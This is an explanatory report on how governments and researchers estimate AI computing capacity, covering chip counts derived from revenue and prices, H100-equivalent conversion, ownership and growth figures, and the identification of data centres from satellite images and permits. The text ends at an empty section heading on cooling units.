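# Estimating AI compute from public and commercial sources for national policy

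## What counts as AI compute, and why governments want to measure it

AI compute is the computing capacity of chips specialised for artificial intelligence. Companies use it to build and run AI models, and it is the largest cost of developing AI. Governments want figures on it because they plan electricity supply, pay for research computers, restrict chip exports and, in some places, regulate models according to how much computing was used to build them. Few governments have official figures. Most of what outsiders know comes from researchers' estimates, which draw on company accounts, chip prices, satellite images, building permits, electricity data, cloud catalogues and developers' technical reports on their models.

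### From chip to data centre

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI, a research group whose data much of this field relies on, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that by late 2025 the five largest designers had together delivered some 20 million of these processors. About half were Nvidia's, and they provided about two-thirds of the computing capacity.

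Chips sit in servers, often eight to a server, with fast links between them so they can share one job. Newer designs link 72 chips in one rack. Racks fill a data centre, a building that supplies electricity and cooling. The owner may use the machines itself or, as a cloud provider, rent them out over the internet.

AI computing work is either training or inference. In training, chips repeatedly pass data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good enough. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or do a task. According to *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), one training run takes far more computing than one answer. Over the life of a system, though, inference usually takes more in total, because developers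 train a model a few times and users call on it constantly. Many chips can do both, so a count of chips does not show how much computing goes to each.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a count of FLOP measures total work. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Running at that speed for a day, it would perform about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Real workloads fall short of the peak, and the share of it they reach is called utilisation.

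IT power is the peak electrical power of a data centre's computing equipment, which includes the chips and the servers, storage and network gear around them. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to IT power, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 draws 120 megawatts. Confusing the chips' rated power with IT power or facility power causes large errors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, puts the total draw of an AI data centre at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips at 1,400 watts each has about 100 kilowatts of chip power and needs about 200 kilowatts of facility power. With a PUE of 1.2, about 168 of those kilowatts would be IT power.

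### The H100-equivalent

Since chips differ so much in speed, adding them up as units makes little sense. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

The cloud company Verda lists a rack of 72 GB300 chips at 360,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 5,000 trillion per chip. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so one GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e and the rack as about 182.

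The conversion leaves out a good deal, including memory and communication between chips. Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) takes both into account, along with arithmetic, when comparing chips for inference. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports Epoch AI's resulting estimate that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps. That is ten times the ratio of their 8-bit speeds. The memory and 4-bit figures for the GB300 below come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

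| | H100 | GB300 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Peak 4-bit speed (same unit) | no 4-bit mode | 15,000 | – |
| Memory | 80 GB | 278 GB | 3.5 |
| Chips in one fast-linked group | usually 8 | 72 | 9 |
| Estimated capacity for agentic inference | 1 | about 25 | 25 |

Memory matters because a chip has to fetch the model's weights before it can calculate with them, and in inference this often takes longer than the calculation itself. Networking matters because a large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips sharing it must keep exchanging results. A second comparison, between the B300 and the GB300, comes close to isolating the effect of networking. The two chips are nearly the same, but the B300 works in groups of eight. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives the B300 an 8-bit speed of 4,500 trillion operations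 per second, which puts the two 11% apart in H100e, but Epoch AI's index puts the GB300 ahead by a factor of 1.9.

The third omission is number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits reduces precision and increases speed. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, in which case it hardly matters which format the conversion uses. The GB300, for example, comes out at 2.5 times an H100 at both 8 and 16 bits. But going from 8 bits to 4 triples the GB300's speed, so a developer whose model tolerates 4-bit numbers can get up to 7.6 times an H100's peak 8-bit speed from a chip that counts as 2.5 H100s. For some other chips, the 8-bit figure itself is partly guesswork. Huawei has published none for its Ascend 910C, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes twice the 16-bit speed.

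These gaps affect totals as well as single chips. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit computing capacity over the same period. A ministry that tracked H100e alone would have badly underestimated how fast the capacity to run AI agents was growing.

H100e is still a reasonable unit for counting hardware, as long as nobody reads it as a measure of useful output. It can be calculated from a specification sheet alone and added up across chips and countries. An inference index requires an assumed workload, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Nexithon Technologies describes an Nvidia system that produced about 48,900 tokens (pieces of words) per second while serving 1,536 requests at once, and about 800 per second while serving five. Each of the five users got their text five times as fast, so neither total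 alone represents the machine's capacity.

### Five quantities under one name

"How much compute" can refer to the chips manufacturers have made, the chips a company owns, the capacity located in a country, the capacity a developer can use, or the compute that went into one model. These amounts can differ greatly, as they do for Amazon's Trainium2 chip.

You et al. estimate that Amazon had deployed between 2 and 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. At 1.5 chips to one H100e, the central figure of 2.5 million equals about 1.7 million H100e. About 1.3 million of the chips are at two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, and so count towards capacity in the United States. Amazon owns the chips, but their main user is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The same hardware would therefore appear under Amazon in a list of owners and under Anthropic in a list of users, and adding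 the two lists together would count it twice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also distinguishes the compute that developers use from the compute that they own. The amount of computation that went into any one Claude model is a separate quantity. It depends on how many chips Anthropic assigned to the job, for how long and at what utilisation, and it is measured in FLOP, whereas the other four quantities are stocks of hardware.

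| Quantity | Main sources | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips made | Accounts of chip designers and their suppliers, prices, analysts' reports | Whether the buyers have installed them |
| Chips owned | Buyers' disclosures, sales broken down by customer | Where the chips are and who rents them |
| Capacity in a country | Customs records, satellite images, permits, electricity data, cloud catalogues | Who controls it and what it does |
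| Capacity a developer can use | Cloud contracts, company statements, known data centres | The split between research, training and inference |
| Compute spent on one model | Technical reports, model cards (the fact sheets published with models) | Whatever the developer kept to itself |

Published estimates of China's share of AI compute vary with what they measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. A newer estimate listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, based on customs records and domestic production, is that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. These figures are compatible because the first counts chips by the company that bought them and the second by the country they reached, over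 different periods and from different records.

Source quality also varies by row. For chips made, the upper end of most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals is about twice the lower end. The deployment lag, which is the time between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre, separates the first row from the third. Evidence on single models is patchier. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* bases the main finding, stated in its title, on the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform as of May 2026.

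### What the OECD found, and whether it still holds

Official interest in measuring AI compute owes much to the OECD's blueprint. Its central finding was that "no country today has sufficient data on" its national AI compute capacity, or a targeted plan for it. The OECD's web page for the report twice omits "sufficient", which makes the claim much stronger, and includes the word only in the list of key takeaways. Many governments had written national AI strategies without checking whether they had the machines to carry them out. The compute a country needs also depends on its strategy. Training the largest models takes a few very big systems, while spreading skills takes many small ones. As examples of the second approach, the OECD names Thailand and Indonesia, where governments have supported clusters in universities.

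The OECD's expert group defined AI compute as "stacks of hardware and software" that support specialised AI workloads efficiently. This is broader than the chip counts that most estimators produce, and the group reported that no all-encompassing unit had been possible. It left each country to decide whether a foreign-owned data centre on its soil counts as "domestic", and whether a machine abroad can. General-purpose equipment also makes AI compute harder to measure, because the size of a data centre does not show how much of it is used for AI. Google, for example, put machine learning at under 15% of its energy use in 2019–21, although that figure is now old.

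The blueprint also includes a survey from March and April 2022. Of the 78 respondents who answered a question about measuring their AI compute capacity, 27% (about 21) said they measured it, 22% used some metrics irregularly, 31% had no metrics and 20% did not know. Survey respondents were organisations and individuals, and only a fifth came from government. The results suggest that even users of AI compute often did not track their own, but they do not show what share of countries did.

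By December 2026 the main finding is three and a half years old, and the OECD has worked on the gap. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta et al., 2025) describes a method for counting the places where cloud providers rent out AI chips. The OECD's *AI compute* data now cover seven providers and list the chip models on offer in each zone. They do not give the number of chips, because the providers do not disclose it through their public interfaces, so a zone with eight H100s would land in the same top tier as one with 80,000. The OECD's *AI Compute* expert group is still helping policymakers establish "a basic framework" for measuring domestic capacity.

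Even in the United States, the best-equipped country, Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare AI computing across countries, and they treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The finding therefore appears to hold as originally worded. Governments have far more data than in 2023, mostly from private researchers, but they still lack the basic count of AI chips running within their borders.

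### The case for using public information

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) examine compute as a means of regulating AI. They argue that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects. They describe four useful properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale AI takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and excludable, because a government can keep someone from getting chips. It is also quantifiable, and a few firms dominate key steps of its supply. To give governments a view of AI development, they first propose using public information about compute to estimate what particular actors can do now and in the future. They also discuss proposals that would require more from companies, including compulsory reporting, an international chip registry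 and workload monitoring. They disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable.

The four properties differ greatly in how much they help an outside estimator. Excludability matters for enforcement but helps little with measurement. Of the other three, quantifiability is the weakest. The paper describes computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, which is fair for an owner who can inspect the racks. An outsider has to infer the number of chips, and the GB300 shows that even with a perfect count, estimates of what the chips can do can differ tenfold. Compute is also an imprecise measure of capability, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware and some specialised models with dangerous abilities need little of it. Sastry and colleagues list both among the limits of their approach. A public estimate is therefore a better guide to how large a model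 a company could train than to how capable that model would be.

The biggest AI computing sites are easy to detect, but detection gets harder as sites get smaller. The concentration of the chip industry is more helpful for estimating compute from public records. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and five designers account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, so the accounts of a few firms and their suppliers provide much of the information needed to estimate the global total.

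## Counting AI chips from company accounts and prices

Chip designers do not regularly publish how many AI chips they sell, but listed companies have to publish their revenue. Dividing revenue by price gives an estimate of the number of chips sold. Epoch AI's database of AI chip sales relies largely on this method and covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI judges that all other makers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly because it would expect to have heard more about any company of AMD's size.

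A count based on sales includes chips that lists of known machines miss. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset covered 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity by comparing the combined performance of the systems in it with public estimates of chip production and sales.

### Nvidia's revenue, chip by chip

For one type of chip in one period, the calculation is:

units = compute revenue × hardware share × share of that chip type ÷ average price

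Epoch AI then converts the units to H100e.

Nvidia reports the revenue of its data centre division every quarter and splits it into compute and networking. Epoch AI uses only the compute part, because networking revenue comes from cables and switches. It also removes 1–5% for software and cloud services. In fiscal 2025, which ran from February 2024 to late January 2025, the division took in $115.3 billion, $102.3 billion of it from compute.

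Epoch AI bases its split by chip type mostly on what Nvidia tells investors about its results. For example, Nvidia said that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of data centre compute revenue the following quarter. Where Nvidia gives no breakdown, Epoch AI groups similar chips, counting the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory, together as "Hopper".

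Prices are harder to establish. Press and analyst reports from 2024 put the H100 between $20,000 and $40,000, and some do not specify whether they mean a bare chip or a chip's share of a whole server. One estimate of parts costs put a complete eight-chip server at 38% more than its chips alone. Little of that premium should reach Nvidia's compute revenue, since companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of the servers. Epoch AI does not model the premium separately but sets its price ranges wide enough to allow for it.

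| Chip | Period | Assumed price | H100e per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 2022–23 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.3 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | 1 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | 1 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | 1 |
| H20, a weaker chip for China | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.15 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | from late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | from mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 | 2.5 |

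In fiscal 2025, for example, the revenue was $102.3 billion. Hopper chips brought in roughly 80% of the revenue over 2023 and 2024, and applying that share to fiscal 2025 gives $81.8 billion. This implies sales of 2.56 million chips at an average price of $32,000, or 3.27 million (28% more) at $25,000.

The 80% share also needs care because it is a rounded average over two years. In fiscal 2025, the H20 made up about 13% of compute revenue and Blackwell brought in $11 billion. Subtracting both, and 3% for software and cloud services, leaves about $75 billion for other Hopper chips, or 73% of compute revenue. At Epoch AI's middle price of $28,200, that is 2.66 million chips. The quarterly entries in Epoch AI's January 2026 data add up to 2.67 million for calendar 2024, almost the same period.

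Converting to H100e leaves the figure for Hopper chips unchanged but greatly changes the figures for others. The same data include 963,000 H20s for 2024, which equal only 144,000 H100e. If an estimator wrongly assigned $1 billion of Hopper revenue to the H20, the chip count would rise by about 47,000, while the estimated capacity would fall by about 23,000 H100e.

Because several inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from each input's range and calculates the resulting number of chips. For the third quarter of 2024, the median result is 791,000 Hopper chips, and 90% of the results fall between 676,000 and 930,000.

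### The check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said how many Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped through October, excluding China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting each die, or piece of silicon, as a GPU. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies, so the figure is 3 million chips. Epoch AI compared the Hopper and Blackwell totals with its model.

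| | Nvidia | Model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper chips | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.5 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The last row assumes 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip. The two errors partly cancel, and for most purposes a 7% error in capacity is small.

However, the Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Hopper prices were partly fitted to the Nvidia figure used to test them. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the cumulative count back almost to where it had been. The model did worse on Blackwell, which is a fairer test.

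Rounding probably doesn't explain the Blackwell gap. The model's 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies, and a chief executive talking about sales would be more likely to round that down than to round it up to 6 million. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high. It also priced every Blackwell chip as a GB200 or GB300, although Nvidia sells some cheaper versions.

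A rough calculation suggests that a combination of these explanations is more likely than any one of them. At middle prices, the model's Blackwell chips cost about $100 billion, or $39,000 each. For the same money to buy 3 million chips, the average price would have to be about $33,000, the very bottom of the GB200 range. Moving the revenue from the 300,000 surplus Hopper chips to Blackwell would alone close a little under half of the gap. An average price of about $36,000, which is plausible, would then close the rest.

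Huang's revenue figure also suggests a problem with Epoch AI's revenue split. He put revenue from the 4 million Hopper chips at about $100 billion, or $25,000 each, while Epoch AI allocates about $126 billion to Hopper. Some of the difference could be rounding, and some could be revenue from servers or from the L40, a cheaper chip that Epoch AI does not count separately. If part of the difference belongs to Blackwell, reallocating it would bring both of Epoch AI's chip counts closer to Nvidia's.

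### Google and Amazon

Google has used its TPUs itself or rented them out, so until recently there was no sales revenue from which to estimate their number. Epoch AI therefore starts from the accounts of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, arranges their production and sells them to Google. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2024, and its executives said that 65–70% of such revenue came from custom processors, or $8–8.5 billion. The other main customer was Meta, which disclosed about $1 billion of spending with Broadcom because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

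There is no public price for a TPU either. Epoch AI adds up the estimated cost of the processor die, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the remaining parts and assembly. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Broadcom's margin on TPUs is probably between 50% and 65%. A TPU that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the lower margin and about $14,300 at the higher one, so the same revenue would mean 43% more chips at the lower margin. Epoch AI estimates a median price of $12,000 for the seventh-generation TPU, and outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

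The mix of TPU versions is even less certain, and estimates of it rely largely on conversations with experts and analysts. The mix greatly affects total computing capacity. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, the new v6e chip made up 10% of the TPUs of 2024 but 27% of their computing capacity in H100e. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the mix and Broadcom's margins that month, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, while its estimate of their computing capacity rose by 36%.

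Amazon designs its Trainium chips largely in-house, and no supplier's accounts show them as clearly as Broadcom's show the TPU. Epoch AI reached its estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, mentioned earlier, by working backwards from two data centre campuses. In a note beside the Trainium2 entries in its database, last edited on January 28, 2026, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that shipments had passed 2 million. On February 5, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI cut its estimate to match, which lowers the estimated capacity of the chips to about 0.9 million H100e.

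Epoch AI has since published the full data centre calculation, which shows why its estimate was too high. About 1 million chips were running at the two campuses at the end of 2025. To estimate the total number of Trainium2 chips, Epoch AI had to guess what share of Anthropic's chips were at these sites (70–85%) and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used (60–90%). This gave 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure implies that the two campuses held about three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, close to the highest share these guesses allow.

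Amazon's number is itself ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running. Still, a single sentence in a results announcement improved the estimate more than satellite images and analysts' reports had. This also shows that estimates for different makers deserve different amounts of trust, even when they appear in the same database.

### From sales to owners

Nvidia often sells chips to server manufacturers and distributors, which build them into servers and sell them on. A company that Nvidia bills for billions of dollars may therefore keep none of the hardware, so a list of Nvidia's direct customers doesn't reliably show who owns the chips. Nvidia's description of its final customers by type is more useful. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of its data centre revenue to large cloud providers. Epoch AI assumes that this share includes purchases through middlemen,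 because they handle so much of the hardware that direct sales alone would be unlikely to reach 50%.

Epoch AI relies on financial analysts to divide that revenue among companies. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google's parent Alphabet at 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Epoch AI averages such figures and adjusts them until they fit Nvidia's statements and the buyers' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue from 11% to about 13% for 2025, because with a constant share, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when AI was driving that spending up.

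Large buyers also get more chips for their money. If they hold a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, the correction is:

chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, this adds 3–6% to their chip counts, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the analysts' shares.

Some owners publish enough to allow a separate estimate. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. It added 197,000 of those GPUs and 290 of those megawatts during that year, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 it published only megawatts, so Epoch AI used the power needs of each type of chip to estimate how many CoreWeave had added. At assumed rental prices, and if rented out 80% of the time, the estimated fleet would have earned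 $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

Epoch AI's combined figures show that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter because of its TPUs.

The method is least informative about the "Other" category, which contains roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. That would be more than 3 million H100e, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Smaller AI cloud companies may own most of it. The category also includes Tesla, with 120,000 H100e by its own count, and many of the projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning computing built to strengthen the AI capabilities of a country other than the United States. Nvidia made 15% of its 2025 data centre revenue from sovereign AI customers, mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore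 and the United Kingdom. Much of the compute that those governments most want to know about is therefore in the "Other" category.

Accounts also record only the first sale, so an owner list based on them misses chips that are later resold, including those diverted to China, which Epoch AI estimates separately. TPUs now present a similar problem, because Epoch AI assigned all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google, but Broadcom has since agreed to supply them directly to Anthropic and others.

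### The world total and how fast it grows

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e of AI chips had been sold by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the chip, often to a server maker, and the chip can then take months to reach a working data centre. If that delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million were.

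The range of 12 to 20 million reflects only the difference between chips sold and chips in use, so it is not a 90% interval. The intervals for individual chips and quarters mostly reflect uncertainty about prices and product mix. Adding up many entries averages out some of that error, but not errors the entries share, such as those from applying one price range to a whole year.

The data's cut-off date also matters. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the database's first release on January 8. Its Nvidia data ended in October 2025, and its total of 15 million H100e is consistent with the 16 million that Epoch AI later gave for chips sold by the end of September. The May total is about 5 million H100e higher than the January total, but the difference comes mainly from the last quarter of 2025 and should not be read as growth during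 the first four months of 2026.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) provides the newest estimate of growth. The computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived. Epoch AI notes that signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026.

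An older Epoch AI estimate, still in circulation, is that capacity grows 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. That rate describes the total stock since 2022, including the surge of 2023, whereas the 2.5-fold rate describes new sales since 2024. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth rate will gradually fall towards 2.5-fold too, and this seems to be happening. The stock tripled in 2025 and, by Li's estimate, grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Applied to the 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025, Li's rate gives about 31 million by mid-2026. The 2.5-fold rate is the better starting point for planning. Over three years it multiplies capacity by 16, whereas the 3.3-fold rate multiplies it by 36.

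A single maker's shipments can grow much faster than the total. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with 65% more chips and twice the computing power of the previous quarter. These shipments equal 2 million H100e, nearly three times the total for all 2024 TPUs in the January data.

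### Retired and broken chips

These totals count every chip sold since 2022 as if it were still in use. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years and does not model retirements or failures. So far, this has little effect on the world total. The January data contain about 1.6 million H100e from 2022 and 2023, and removing all of them would lower the total at the end of 2025 by only 8%.

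Chip failures matter little for the same reason. When the stock of chips triples every year, the average chip is less than a year old. If, for illustration, 5% of working chips broke each year and nobody replaced them, the working stock would be about 4% smaller than the number sold. If growth slowed to 30% a year and stayed there, the gap would eventually reach about 16%.

The shortcut is therefore safe only while sales grow fast. It is already riskier for a single country or university system that bought most of its chips in 2022 and has added few since. Estimating such an owner's stock requires an inventory, or at least an assumed lifespan for each year's purchases.

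### If companies publish less

Companies have to report revenue, but they can choose whether to disclose much of the detail this method needs. AMD, for example, reports AI chips and ordinary server processors as one data centre figure. It disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI had to assume that they made up 25–40% of $3.24 billion, or $0.8–1.3 billion. The top of that range is about 60% above the bottom, and uncertainty about prices makes the range of possible chip counts wider still. For the MI325X, one of AMD's chips of that period, the assumed price runs from $10,000 to $20,000.

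Estimates for Nvidia would suffer most if the company stopped commenting on how its revenue splits between chip generations. At mid-range prices, a dollar spent on GB200s in 2025 bought about 1.7 times as many H100e as a dollar spent on Hopper chips. Someone who knew only total compute revenue could therefore be wrong by up to that factor in a quarter when one generation was replacing the other. The error would shrink once the new generation had taken over. The revenue method would still work for Nvidia without these comments, but less well.

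The TPU estimate is less reliable because it depends on separating Google from Broadcom's other customers. In 2024 there were two main buyers of custom AI processors. By June 2026, Broadcom cited six core customers, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that it has since begun shipping OpenAI's first chips. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts AI chip revenue at $16.7 billion for a single quarter, not far below the $20 billion for all of fiscal 2025. If custom processors still make up 65% of that revenue, an error of ten percentage points in Google's share of custom processor sales would shift the estimate by $1.1 billion, or about 90,000 TPUs in one quarter at $12,000 per chip.

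Estimators could then turn to the supply chain and count the silicon wafers, memory and packaging capacity that each designer uses. Epoch AI already tracks these for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A forecast for Amazon's Trainium2 chip suggests this approach can work. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations at TSMC to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year. SemiAnalysis's chart puts production in 2025 at about four times that of 2024, so the forecast implies roughly 1.4 million over the two years, the number Amazon later announced. One accurate forecast is not enough to show that the method is reliable. The allocations also come from analysts' reports, though they do not depend on what a chip designer chooses to tell its investors.

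## Measuring data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements

Sales figures can give a world total for chips, but they don't show where the chips are. Data centres are easier to locate because the large ones take up a lot of land, need conspicuous power and cooling equipment, and usually require permits from local authorities. Epoch AI has used this evidence since November 2025 to build an open database of AI data centres. By late November 2026, the database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. Epoch AI counts several buildings as one site if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an operator or hardware owner.

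The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good site to follow because so much evidence about it is public. Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts its capacity at 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100e, across eight buildings.

### Finding and recognising a site

Abilene was easy to find because Epoch AI already had it in an older database of GPU clusters. For other sites, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes searching news, company announcements, social media and other databases, and sometimes scanning a map. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's.

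Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of an AI data centre. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips uses about ten times as much power as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Liquid carries the heat out of the racks, and machines around the building or on its roof release it into the air. These machines include cooling towers, which evaporate water and have a few very large fans, and air-cooled chillers, which look like long boxes with many small fans on top.

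Analysts also look for backup generators and a substation. The generators appear as rows of narrow rectangles without fans. In the United States, a substation usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building. None of these features is enough by itself to identify a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide for analysts, warns that a substation beside a data centre may serve other customers. A warehouse can be as large as a data centre, but it has trucks and loading areas along its sides and little else.

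Free satellite images are good enough to follow construction. The European satellite Sentinel-2 takes frequent pictures in which each pixel covers ten metres, so analysts can see when builders clear the land and when the roofs go on. At Abilene, clearing began in May 2024. Google Earth's free images are much sharper, but users cannot choose the date and the pictures are often old.

Analysts need a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel or better to count the fans on a chiller, and they generally have to pay for recent images that sharp. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a single image can cost several thousand dollars. A sharp aerial image of Abilene shows rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, so Epoch AI concluded that the site uses air-cooled chillers.

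### What permits and company statements add

Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Generator capacity is often close to the data centre's peak power, but Epoch AI warns that it can be much lower, especially at the largest sites. Tax agreements, such as the one for Crusoe's Goodnight data centre in Texas, usually describe the project and the investment the company has promised in return for a lower tax bill.

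Permits can reveal a project early. Crusoe applied to build a 360 MW gas power plant at Abilene five months before Stargate's public announcement and received approval six days later, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects and data centres. The applicant's name sometimes doesn't show which company is behind a project. Meta, for instance, has used a holding company called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*.

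However, 360 MW would have been a poor guide to the size of the Abilene campus, whose eight buildings can draw nearly 1,200 MW by Epoch AI's estimate. The Texas Tribune reports that the 2024 permits cover 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators. The permits allow continuous use, but Crusoe told reporters that the turbines were only for backup, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. These were minor permits, which involve little public notice. Floodlight counted at least 38 Texas data centres that had received minor permits since 2024, so a search limited to major permits would miss many sites.

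Applications for future equipment are even harder to interpret. The Texas Tribune reports that Abilene's developers have asked to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. That suggests a much bigger campus, but not necessarily more computing for OpenAI, which has pulled out of the Abilene expansion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

Equipment at a site can also differ from the permits. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, while the permits covered 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By October 2025, 12 turbines were visible.

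Company statements can provide details that images cannot. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave both the power capacity of the Abilene site and the number of GPUs. But company statements can also overstate progress. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with images for a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Its schedule also slipped, from opening by the third quarter of 2025 to finishing a first phase in December 2026.

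### From cooling units to chips

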